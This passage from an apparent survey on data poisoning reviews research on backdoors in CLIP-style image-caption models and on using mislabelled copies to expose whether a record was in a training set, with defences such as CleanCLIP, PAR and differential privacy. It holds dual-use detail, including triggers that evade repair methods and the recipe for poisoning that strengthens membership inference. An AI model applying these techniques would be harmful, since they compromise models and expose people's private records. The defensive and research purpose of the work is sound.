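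The defence was tested on models trained on 1 million image-caption pairs. The attack gave 16 photographs 50 false captions each (800 pairs, or 0.08%), and succeeded on 15 photographs without the defence and 2 with it. The defence also reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor using 150 pairs (0.015%) from 78% to 0%. It lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%, but raised linear-probe accuracy from 22.2% to 24.1%.

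Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found a much larger loss of accuracy on 3 million pairs, where RoCLIP replaced captions on every second pass to resist more poison. Zero-shot accuracy was 5.8%, against 19.4% for ordinary CLIP. Some of the gap may arise because they trained RoCLIP for half as long, since longer training made the attacks more successful.

In the same paper, *Better Safe than Sorry*, they proposed SafeCLIP. They had found that one ordinary pass through the data can make poisoned pairs look as well matched as clean ones, so SafeCLIP delays matching images with captions:

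1. For five passes, it trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. The dog photograph moves towards other dogs and the basketball caption towards other basketball captions.
2. It makes one pass with the usual CLIP loss, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This loosely aligns large groups of images and captions, but is too weak to join a dog to a basketball caption.
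3. It measures how similar each image is to its caption and fits two bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form a "safe" set.
4. It trains on safe pairs with the CLIP loss and on the rest as separate images and captions. After each pass it ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

On 3 million pairs with 0.05% poisoned (about 1,500), the first safe set contained 18% of the data, and 0.0006% of that set was poisoned. The success rate fell from 93.75% to 0% for attacks on single photographs and from 100% to 0% for the patch backdoor. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, about one percentage point below ordinary CLIP, but average accuracy over ten datasets rose slightly. Training took about 30% longer.

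When the poisoning rate rose to 0.5%, SafeCLIP's warm-up no longer separated most poisoned pairs from clean ones, although a patch backdoor at that rate still failed on a set of 80,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues found that SafeCLIP's separation method did no better than chance on a photo-filter trigger, but they did not run the later steps of the defence, which might have stopped the attack.

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* describes a 2025 defence that uses optimal transport, a way of pairing two sets of items so that the total mismatch between pairs is as small as possible.

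### Repairing a trained model with clean pairs

Many developers download a trained model and never see its training data. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) proposed that these developers repair the model by fine-tuning it. The researchers first trained a CLIP model on 3 million pairs, of which they had poisoned 1,500 (0.05%). The model then gave the attacker's label to 99.9% of images with the patch.

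Fine-tuning this model on 100,000 clean pairs with the usual CLIP loss left the rate at 99.8%, probably because clean images do not contain the trigger. CleanCLIP adds a second loss:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{self}}$$

$L_{\text{self}}$ matches each image with a distorted copy of itself, and each caption with a reworded copy. Minimizing it requires the image encoder to represent the picture's content without help from the caption, which weakens the shortcut from trigger to label. For a trigger blended over the whole image, the average cosine similarity between a picture's embeddings with and without the trigger was 0.19 in the poisoned model, 0.72 after repair, and 0.80 in a model never trained on poisoned data.

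The patch backdoor's success rate fell to 10.5%, and accuracy went from 19.1% to 18.1%. Using $L_{\text{self}}$ alone lowered the success rate to 0.9% but cut accuracy to 13.1%, because the images and captions drifted out of alignment.

CleanCLIP depends heavily on the clean data. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 50% of the time. Applying the same two losses during the original training, with the poison present, left the patch working 91% of the time. Bansal and colleagues took their clean pairs from Conceptual Captions, which they assumed was free of poison. Huang and colleagues later found what may be an accidental backdoor in that dataset, so even a well-known source may need checking.

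The BadCLIP attack gets around this repair. The attacker uses a copy of the model to design a trigger that places images among genuine examples of the target class, so they do not form a separate cluster for CleanCLIP to break up. In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time before repair and 69.9% after CleanCLIP.

Their own method, CleanerCLIP, adds finer distinctions between captions. In each pass, it picks up to 3,000 captions and makes two short versions of each. One keeps the main facts, such as "black dog chases ball". The other changes a noun, verb or adjective, as in "black dog chases car". Training moves each image towards the true version of its caption and away from the false one. Xun and colleagues argue that this disturbs the exact features the trigger was imitating.

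BadCLIP's success rate fell to 17.9%. Accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 52.6% after CleanCLIP and 58.8% before any repair. The repair used 1,000 altered captions against the other attacks and 3,000 against BadCLIP. A real defender would not know which attack to expect, but could always use 3,000, because using more captions hardly affected accuracy.

These repair studies tested only backdoors. An earlier proposal for a single poisoned photograph was to fine-tune on a clean dataset about as large as the poisoned one, which loses much of the advantage of a repair that uses few resources.

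### Attackers who know the defence

BadCLIP requires access to the model, but Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) showed in *Perturb and Recover* that an attacker can weaken CleanCLIP just by choosing a different trigger pattern. CleanCLIP's distortions look more like random noise than like stripes or lettering, so a regular pattern is more likely to survive them. Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them (0.5%) poisoned, and then repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The table gives attack success rates for the ResNet-50 version, including those for PAR, their own repair method.

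| Trigger | No repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles over the whole image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Giving more weight to CleanCLIP's second loss did not disable the striped-patch trigger. Adding stripes to the distortions disabled the trigger whose stripes covered the whole image, but the lettering trigger still worked. RoCLIP also did badly against several of these triggers, though Singh and colleagues had adapted it for fine-tuning, which it was not designed for.

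PAR does not depend on guessing the trigger. It pushes the model's embeddings of clean images and captions away from those of the poisoned model, while the usual CLIP loss keeps matching pairs together. For images, let $\phi_P$ be the poisoned encoder and $\phi$ the one under repair. The distance over a batch of $B$ images is

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} \|\phi(x_n) - \phi_P(x_n)\|^2.$$

The push stops when $S$ exceeds 2.15. Because the embeddings have length 1, this means an average cosine of about −0.08, so the new embeddings are roughly at right angles to the old ones. The model then has to rebuild its matches from clean data, which does not train it to respond to the trigger again. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 53%, much as it did with CleanCLIP.

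PAR also works with synthetic images and captions, which reduces the need for trusted data. On a vision transformer backdoored with a striped patch, PAR with 500,000 synthetic pairs cut the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 3.7%, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 48.0%.

Defences that act earlier have faced weaker tests, mostly from their own developers. RoCLIP's developers tried false captions from similar-looking classes, such as cat captions for a dog, and reported that the defence still worked. Against SafeCLIP, they put a trigger on correctly captioned pictures of the target class to exploit the training on images alone, but the attack never succeeded. They argued that Carlini's chain of blended images would also fail, but did not test this. PatchSearch withstood an attack that pasted five triggers on each poisoned image instead of one.

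The filter from Huang and colleagues relies on poisoned images standing apart from clean ones. BadCLIP avoids this separation, but their main tests did not include BadCLIP. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, write that defences often fail against attackers who adapt. This claim is well supported for CleanCLIP, but there is too little evidence to extend it to the filters or SafeCLIP.

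Some recent work leaves the model's encoders unchanged. *Neural Antidote* (2025) reconstructs a likely trigger, then adjusts the text prompt for each class so that images with the trigger no longer match the attacker's class. Over seven backdoors, the average attack success rate was 0.39% and accuracy was 58.9%. Since the image encoder stays poisoned, this would not protect a linear probe trained on its features. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) addresses the earlier step of detecting whether a vision-language model has a backdoor.

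### How far the results extend to large models

| Defence | Largest test | Tested on single photographs | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' filter | About 12 million pairs for detection, 2.3 million for retraining | Yes | None |
| PatchSearch | 127,000 images | No | None |
| RoCLIP and SafeCLIP | 3 million pairs | Yes | None |
| CleanCLIP | Model trained on 400 million pairs | No | 100,000 to 250,000 pairs |
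| CleanerCLIP | Model trained on 400 million pairs | No | 500,000 pairs |
| PAR | Model trained on 400 million pairs | No | 250,000 pairs, real or synthetic |

The 400-million-pair results are only partly reassuring, because in each case the researchers added the backdoor by fine-tuning OpenAI's finished model on about half a million pairs. Bansal and colleagues, for example, planted 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 (0.3%), and CleanCLIP then reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%. This realistically tests the situation of someone who downloads a model that an attacker has altered. It does not show that the same repair would remove a backdoor learned throughout pretraining, which the CleanCLIP experiments tested only up to 3 million pairs.

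Within that range, more clean pretraining data seemed to help. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the attack's success rate after CleanCLIP was about 25% for a model trained on 500,000 pairs and 10% for one trained on 3 million.

For the other defences, the main obstacle at larger scales may be the compute they need. Both filters require a full training run before the real one, unless a smaller model can do the filtering. SafeCLIP avoids the extra run, but its safe set starts at 18% and grows by only one percentage point per pass, so after ten passes more than two-thirds of the captions would still be unmatched to their images.

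## How mislabelled copies expose whether a record was in the training set

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that an attacker who poisons a training set with a few mislabelled copies of someone else's record can use the trained model to learn whether the genuine record was in the set. The paper also describes an untargeted attack on everyone's records at once and a way to extract secrets from language models.

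### The membership game

Researchers describe membership inference as a game between a trainer and an attacker. The target is a record $(x, y)$, such as a photograph $x$ with its correct label $y$.

1. The trainer draws a dataset $D$ and decides at random whether to add the target.
2. The trainer trains a model on the result.
3. The attacker queries the model and guesses whether the target was included.

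Tramèr and colleagues add one step. Before training starts, the attacker submits a poisoned dataset $D_{\text{adv}}$, which the trainer mixes in with the rest. The attacker then has to tell apart models trained on

$$D \cup D_{\text{adv}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \cup D_{\text{adv}} \cup \{(x,y)\}.$$

The attacker knows the target and the training method and can obtain similar data, but doesn't know which other records are in $D$. They submit poison once and take no further part in training. The poison does not have to look natural. The attacker wants the membership test to give a correct answer, whereas *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes attackers who use poison to make such tests give wrong answers.

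Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference test. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two imaginary tests in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. In practice, the simple error-threshold test was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model, yet it identified no members when the researchers allowed only 0.1% of non-members to be misclassified as members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

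### Why adding correct copies hides membership

The attacker needs poison that makes the genuine record change the model's answers as much as possible. Adding many correctly labelled copies of the target would make the two cases harder to tell apart, because the model would memorise the photograph and be confident about it whether or not the genuine record was in the training set.

For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority label of the $k$ training records most similar to it. Suppose $k = 3$ and the target is a photograph of a ship. The attacker adds two exact copies to the training set, one labelled "ship" and one labelled "truck", and a slightly altered copy labelled "truck". After training, they run the classifier on the original photograph.

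| Was the genuine record in the training set? | Three nearest records | Votes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Genuine record (ship), exact copy (ship), exact copy (truck) | 2 ship, 1 truck | Ship |
| No | Exact copy (ship), exact copy (truck), altered copy (truck) | 1 ship, 2 truck | Truck |

The answer is "ship" if and only if the genuine record was in the training set, provided that no other training record is as close to the photograph as the altered copy. If the attacker had added three correct copies, the answer would have been "ship" either way.

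Tramèr and colleagues also prove that some records are perfectly safe from membership inference unless someone poisons the data. If a record sits among many similar ones with the same label, removing it doesn't change the classifier's answer to any query, so no test can detect whether it was in the training set better than chance. Poisoning makes the classifier's answer depend on whether that record is present.

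### The likelihood-ratio test

Neural networks have no such clean tie-break. Training involves randomness, so two models trained on the same data give slightly different answers, and the attacker needs a statistical test. Tramèr and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues had introduced a year earlier.

The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, including the target in half of them. Each shadow model gives the target's correct label some probability $p$, which the attacker converts to a score:

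$$\phi(p) = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The raw probabilities bunch up near 0 or 1, but the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the target, and another to the scores from models trained without it. They then query the real model, compute its score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and compare how well the two curves explain it:

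$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large ratio suggests that the target was a member. The attacker chooses the threshold according to how many false accusations they will accept.

For example, suppose the average score is 6 with the target and 4 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the real model gives the correct label a probability of 99.75%, its score is about 6 and the ratio is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the attacker must require a score of about 7.1, which only 14% of models trained on the target would reach. If the averages were 4 apart instead of 2, the figure would be 82%. Poisoning can therefore make the test much more powerful by widening the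 gap.

LiRA works better than a single error threshold because it compares the model's error on each record with shadow models' errors on the same record. A blurred or unusual photograph may have a high error even when the model trained on it, and an easy one may have a low error even when the model did not. In tests by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, while the best earlier attack they re-ran identified 2.2%. Another version needs less computation because all its shadow models are trained without the target, so the attacker can reuse them for new targets, but it performed slightly worse.

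### Making the genuine record an outlier

Without poison, LiRA works best on outliers, such as images that someone labelled wrongly by accident. A model that trained on an outlier fits it far better than a model that did not. Most records are not outliers, so Tramèr and colleagues turn them into outliers by changing the data around them. They add $r$ copies of the target, all with the same wrong label $y'$:

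$$D_{\text{adv}} = \{(x, y'), \dots, (x, y')\}$$

The model learns from the mislabelled copies that the photograph of a ship shows a truck. If the training set also contains the genuine record, that record contradicts the copies, and the model has to change noticeably to fit it even partly. The attacker adds the same copies to the training data of every shadow model so that the shadow models resemble the real model.

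The researchers chose 250 random CIFAR-10 images as targets and trained 128 models, each on a random half of the dataset (25,000 images) plus the poison. Each model served once as the model under attack, with the other 127 as shadow models. They repeated the experiment with 1 to 16 copies of each target.

On CIFAR-10, adding a single mislabelled copy of a record raised the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 7% to about 12%. Eight copies, or 0.03% of the 25,000 images, raised it to 59%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the rate from 22% to 69%. Poisoning also reduced the share of CIFAR-10 non-members wrongly flagged when the attacker identified half of the members, from 24% to 0.05%.

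One of the targets was a ship. Without poison, models gave the correct label a probability of 99.99% to 100% if they had trained on the record and 99.98% to 100% if they had not, so the probability revealed almost nothing about membership. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training set, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the record and 0% to 2.4% for those that had not, so only models that had trained on it gave probabilities above 2.4%.

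The budget of eight copies is for one target. To save computing time, the researchers attacked all 250 targets at once, so each model trained on up to 4,000 mislabelled images (16% of its clean data). This lowered the models' ordinary accuracy from 92% to 88%. Attacking the targets together could also have inflated the results if the attacks had helped one another, but the test did no better than before on images that were not targets, and an experiment with only 50 targets gave similar results.

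### Which records lose the most protection

To see which images are most at risk, the researchers ran LiRA without poison on all of CIFAR-10 and selected the 5% of images it identified most often and the 5% it identified least often. They then trained new models so that luck in the first round would not carry over, and added four mislabelled copies (0.016% of the training set) for each selected image.

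For the best-protected images, poisoning raised the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. The most exposed images already had a rate of 73% without poisoning, which changed it little. Some of these images were obvious outliers, such as a bird that the dataset's creators had labelled "cat".

Whether a record is an outlier depends on the rest of the training set, which an attacker can change, so a person whose record looks like everyone else's can't assume it is safe. A developer who checks a model's privacy by testing typical records on unpoisoned data may also underestimate how much the model could reveal about those records.

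### What the attacker needs

Training 128 shadow models is practical for small image classifiers but not for very large models. With enough poison, the attacker may not need any. Shadow models are normally needed because scores differ widely between records, so each record needs its own threshold. Sixteen mislabelled copies push the model's confidence in every target down to a similar low range, so one threshold works for nearly all of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a single-threshold test without shadow models had a true-positive rate of 0.1% with no poison and 43% with 16 copies (0.06%), again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

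The attacker must know the target before training, to copy it, and afterwards, to query it. An approximate version may be enough. Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacker a different image from the dataset that closely resembled the target, often the same kind of object from another angle. The attacker used only that image to poison and query. With four copies, the true-positive rate was lower than with the exact image by a factor of less than 1.6. LiRA without poison lost a similar share of its power.

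The choice of wrong label matters little as long as every copy has the same one. A random wrong label worked slightly better than either the most or the least plausible one. Giving each of four copies a different wrong label worked much worse, and at low false-positive rates the attack did worse than with no poisoning. Mixed labels make the model spread its probability across many classes, and training on the genuine record barely changes that.

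Exact copies of the image worked better than copies with added noise, copies that were rotated or shifted, or copies changed to make a model especially confident of their true class. A developer who looks for identical images with conflicting labels should find the exact copies. The researchers did not try to hide the poison, because they wanted to know how much harm it could do in the worst case.

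Encrypting the training process does not prevent the attack. Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data, but it guarantees only that participants learn nothing beyond the finished model, and the finished model is what leaks the information. A participant can also follow every rule and still choose what data to contribute.

### Limiting the loss of each record

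The attack depends on one record having a large effect on the model, so a natural defence is to limit that effect. Tramèr and colleagues tried loss clipping. The usual training loss on a record is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the record's label. If the model has learned to label the ship as a truck and gives "ship" a probability of 0.4%, the genuine record has a loss of 5.5, which forces the model to adjust. Clipping at $C = 1$ scales that loss down to 1, so the record has less than a fifth of its normal effect.

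At this moderate limit, a single mislabelled copy still helped the attacker somewhat. More copies made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates, because the genuine record could no longer counteract them. Clipping therefore removed most of the advantage of poisoning, but it did not make the records private, because LiRA without poison worked almost as well as it did without clipping.

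A much tighter limit, $C = 0.001$, affects any record whose label the model gives a probability below 99.9%. Without poisoning, LiRA then did barely better than chance, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, or about 45% more errors. Poisoning helped again at this limit, raising the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates by up to a factor of three. The researchers did not explain why. The moderate limit did nothing against their untargeted attack, in which the attacker supplies half of the training data.

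### What differential privacy guarantees

Loss clipping comes with no proof that it protects privacy. The usual way to get such a proof is to train with DP-SGD, which limits how much each record can change the model at each training step and then adds random noise to the combined change. Training this way satisfies the definition of differential privacy given earlier, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

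The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record, including poisoned ones. In the membership game, $D_{\text{adv}}$ is present in both cases and only the target differs, so the guarantee for the target is the same with no poison, eight copies or a thousand. If $S$ is the set of models that would lead the attacker to answer "member", the definition becomes

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

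By this formula, the 59% true-positive rate that Tramèr and colleagues reached at a 0.1% false-positive rate would be impossible for any $\varepsilon$ below about 6.4. They did not train any models with differential privacy, so their claim that it would stop the attack is based on its definition.

The guarantee also limits how certain an attacker can become. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the limit for an attacker who begins with a belief $\lambda$ that the record is a member. With $\delta = 0$, their belief after seeing the model is at most

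$$\sigma\left(\varepsilon + \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The table applies both formulas, again with $\delta = 0$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% |
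| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | No useful limit |

The guarantee covers one record. If a person contributed five photographs, the limit on how well an attacker can tell whether that person took part is based on $5\varepsilon$.

Protection against the poison itself weakens with each record the attacker plants. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measure an attack by its cost $J$, which is the average distance between the trained model and what the attacker wants. They proved that an attacker who changes $k$ records in a dataset $D$ to produce $\tilde{D}$ cannot reduce the cost below

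$$J(\tilde{D}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D).$$

This holds for $\delta = 0$ and a cost that is never negative. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the cost takes at least 7 poisoned records, and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the minimums are 1 and 5. Backdoor attacks on captioned images use hundreds of poisoned pairs, too many for the formula to guarantee meaningful protection.

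These are minimums, and a real attacker may need far more. Ma and colleagues' attacks on two kinds of private training succeeded once they could change enough records, but the defence held up better than the formula guarantees. They could not tell how much of the difference came from weaknesses in their own attack. DP-SGD may also limit poisoning in ways the formula leaves out. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), poisoned records tend to change a model more than clean ones do, and in different directions. DP-SGD counteracts both by limiting how much each record can change the model at each step and by adding noise.

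A developer could therefore use private training and still end up with a backdoored model that reveals very little about any one person's record.

### Which privacy settings work in practice

Developers use values of $\varepsilon$ much larger than those that give a strong guarantee. Companies often use 7 or more, according to *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024). At that level, the guarantee permits an attacker to be right 99.9% of the time, yet the best known attacks do poorly.

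Lowy and colleagues explain this by the attacker's limited knowledge. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows every record except the target, whereas a real one usually knows only what kind of people the data came from. Lowy and colleagues proved that for one simple private method and certain populations, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ protects against this weaker attacker as well as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ protects against the stronger one, limiting either attacker to 52.5% accuracy.

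Lowy and colleagues' explanation is less reassuring when the attacker can poison the data. In their simulations, the extra protection shrank as the data became more varied, because a varied dataset is more likely to contain an outlier that is easy to identify. Mislabelled copies create such an outlier. An $\varepsilon$ that is safe for ordinary data might therefore be unsafe for poisoned data, although they did not test this.

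The most direct evidence comes from *Chameleon* (2023), which describes a poisoning attack for models that return only a predicted label and tests it on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD at different settings.

| $\varepsilon$ | Model accuracy | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 84.3% | 22.6% | 34.8% | 42.9% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 6.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |
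| 50 | 56.8% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 21.1% |
| 16 | 56.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 54.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 49.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The last column is the most informative. Random guessing would score 10% there, so the attack was close to useless at $\varepsilon = 4$ and only slightly better at $\varepsilon = 8$. The zeros probably overstate the protection, since guessing would score 1% and 5% in those columns. The attack scores each record using at most 64 yes-or-no answers, so its scores may be too coarse for such strict thresholds.

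Most of the accuracy loss came at the weakest privacy setting. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points between ordinary training and $\varepsilon = 100$, perhaps partly because the researchers also stopped using altered copies of the training images, which are known to work badly with DP-SGD. Going from 100 to 8 lowered accuracy by only 3 more points. In this experiment, at least, a developer who had already accepted private training would have gained little accuracy from a loose setting.

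Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on a value for $\varepsilon$, and none of its experiments included poisoned data. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, de Carvalho Bertoli (2026) attacked models from a 2025 exercise run by NIST. Four simulated organisations had trained classifiers on soybean genes, which stood in for sensitive genetic data. At $\varepsilon = 10$, neither of two tests identified any members at a false-positive rate of up to 3%. At $\varepsilon = 200$, a simplified form of LiRA found no members at a rate of 1%, but a test that combined eight signals found 4 of 13.

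The stricter setting was also close to unusable. When de Carvalho Bertoli simulated the organisations training a shared model, the model reached about 93% accuracy without privacy and 80% to 85% at $\varepsilon = 200$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, accuracy fell to between 16% and 47% on a task with four possible answers. Thirteen members are too few for precise rates. The models also had over 125,000 gene variants to learn from but very few plants, which makes memorisation and private training unusually troublesome.

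Other results at $\varepsilon = 10$ are more encouraging but come from easier tests. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) generated artificial health records from real ones and tested whether an attacker could identify eight people by looking for close matches. The attack failed, and the paper describes $\varepsilon = 5$ as fairly conservative for this use. *DIME* (2026), which presents a new attack on image generators, notes that earlier attacks also failed at standard settings on small datasets, but argues that defeating weak attacks is not very good evidence for a defence. The soybean results support that argument, because the model that withstood one test at $\varepsilon = 200$ failed against another.

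In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) consider differential privacy meaningful only at $\varepsilon \le 1$ and its loss of accuracy too high for many uses. They recommend ordinary techniques against overfitting instead. On CIFAR-10, stronger versions of these techniques cut LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 10.3% to 2.7%, and starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

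This is a much better trade-off than DP-SGD offers, but these techniques may not protect against a poisoner. They work by making models less overconfident about the records they trained on. Mislabelled copies do not depend on that overconfidence, since they lower the model's confidence in the correct label whether or not it trained on the genuine record. The models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked already used some of the milder techniques, including randomly flipped and cropped images, and eight copies were still enough to expose most of the targets.

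## Membership attacks with natural-looking poison, limited access or a poisoned base model

An attacker who uses mislabelled copies has to submit plainly wrong labels, know the target record before training, and see the finished model's confidence. Attackers who can't do one of these can still learn something about which records were in the training set, though usually less. Those who control the base model or the training code can learn far more.

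### Exposing a whole class

In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to expose the members of an entire class, such as every airplane photograph in a training set. Their attacker does not need to know any particular record before training.

In the simple version, the attacker collects other airplane photographs and still gives each one a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes. The model can no longer separate the genuine airplanes from the mislabelled ones by their general appearance, so it memorises details of individual photographs, which makes members easier to recognise.

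A person checking the labels would notice this, so the second version uses images that look correctly labelled. It works in transfer learning, where a developer takes an existing feature extractor $g$ (an image encoder) and trains a small classifier on top. The attacker picks an airplane photograph $x_{\text{base}}$ and a photograph $x$ of something else, such as a truck, and searches for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \|g(x') - g(x_{\text{base}})\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \tfrac{16}{255}.$$

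The constraint lets each colour value change by at most about 6% of its range. The altered image still looks like a truck, so a person would label it "truck", but the extractor gives it nearly the same features as an airplane. The classifier therefore treats it as a mislabelled airplane.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 poisoned images added to 10,000 clean ones (9% of the combined data). The third column shows the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

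| Feature extractor | Poison | Member ranked higher | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | 60% | 1.1% |
| Frozen | Wrong labels | 93% | 7.4% |
| Frozen | Natural-looking | 86% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 58% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned | Wrong labels | 94% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Natural-looking | 59% | 1.3% |

Natural-looking poison greatly improved the ranking but hardly helped the attacker identify anyone with confidence. These figures come from a simple test without shadow models, and Chen and colleagues report that the poison also helped a stronger test. More fundamentally, the natural-looking version requires the attacker to know which extractor the developer will use. It stops working if the developer fine-tunes that extractor, because the truck then no longer has an airplane's features.

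Ordinary remedies for overfitting also worked well. When the developer ended training once the error on held-out images stopped falling, the ranking figure for wrong labels fell from 93% to 57%. Accuracy was 85%, about the same as for a model trained without poison or defences.

*Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) found that backdoor poison, which is made for other purposes, changed the results of membership tests less than mislabelled copies did.

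### When the model returns only a label

A model might return only a label, such as whether a loan is approved, without a confidence score. Earlier membership tests for such models estimated how much an image had to change before its label did. On CIFAR-10, the best of them identified 1.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and needed about 2,500 queries per image. *Chameleon* reports that adding a fixed number of mislabelled copies to the training data, as Tramèr and colleagues did, lowered the share of members identified to 0%.

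The copies backfire when the model returns only labels, because the attacker can then see a change in confidence only if it changes the label. In the earlier ship example, 16 mislabelled copies made membership easy to infer from the probabilities, but a label-only model would probably answer "truck" whether or not it had trained on the genuine record. With no copies, it would answer "ship" in both cases. The attacker needs an intermediate number of copies, so that the model answers "ship" only if it trained on the genuine record.

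That number differs between records, so the attacker searches for it:

1. Train eight shadow models without the target and average the probability they give its correct label.
2. If the average is above 15%, add one mislabelled copy and train a new set of models.
3. Stop when the average falls to 15% or below, or when the copies reach a set maximum.

None of these models has to be trained on the genuine record. Training on that record keeps the probability of the correct label higher, so models trained without it switch to the wrong label first.

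After the real model is trained, the attacker queries it with about 64 slightly altered versions of the target, using only versions that shadow models treat much like the original. The attacker then counts the wrong answers. Few errors suggest that the target was a member.

At a 1% false-positive rate, this method identified 22.8% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed number of copies. It used an average of 1.4 copies per target, or 0.006% of the 25,000 training images. On CIFAR-100 it identified 52.5% of members with an average of 0.6 copies (0.002%). At least 40% of those targets must have needed no poison, presumably because models that had not trained on them often mislabelled them anyway.

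Hiding the model's confidence scores still limits the attacker. With access to the scores, LiRA identified 16.2% of CIFAR-10 members at the same false-positive rate without poison, and 91.4% with eight poisoned copies of each target. But a poisoned model leaked more membership information with its scores hidden than an unpoisoned model did with its scores visible.

### When one party supplies half the data

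Suppose two hospitals want to train a model on their combined records without showing them to each other. If one is malicious, it may control half the training data. Tramèr and colleagues simulated this with 12,500 CIFAR-10 images from each party. The attacker gave all its images the same label, which turned most of the other party's images into outliers.

To identify half of the honest party's images, an attacker had to misclassify 24% of non-members as members without poison, but only 3% with it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, poison raised the true-positive rate only from 9% to 16%. This attack is far weaker than the targeted one, but it affects nearly all of the honest party's records at once, and the attacker does not have to know any of them before training.

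Secure multiparty computation cannot prevent this, because it does not limit what the finished model reveals. That is acceptable when people know how much a result reveals, such as when two millionaires use it to find out who is richer and the result reveals exactly one bit. No one can easily work out how much a neural network reveals, and here the attacker's data increased that amount. Encryption also stops the honest party from seeing that every label in the other party's data is the same.

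The damage to the model would be obvious, however. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, repeated the attack on five datasets, and it lowered accuracy by 40 to 55 percentage points. The honest party would probably discard such a model. But if both parties receive the finished model at the same time, the attacker can still use it to test whether records were in the training data. An attacker interested in only a few records could instead use mislabelled copies of just those records, which would do little damage to accuracy.

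### Extracting secrets from language models

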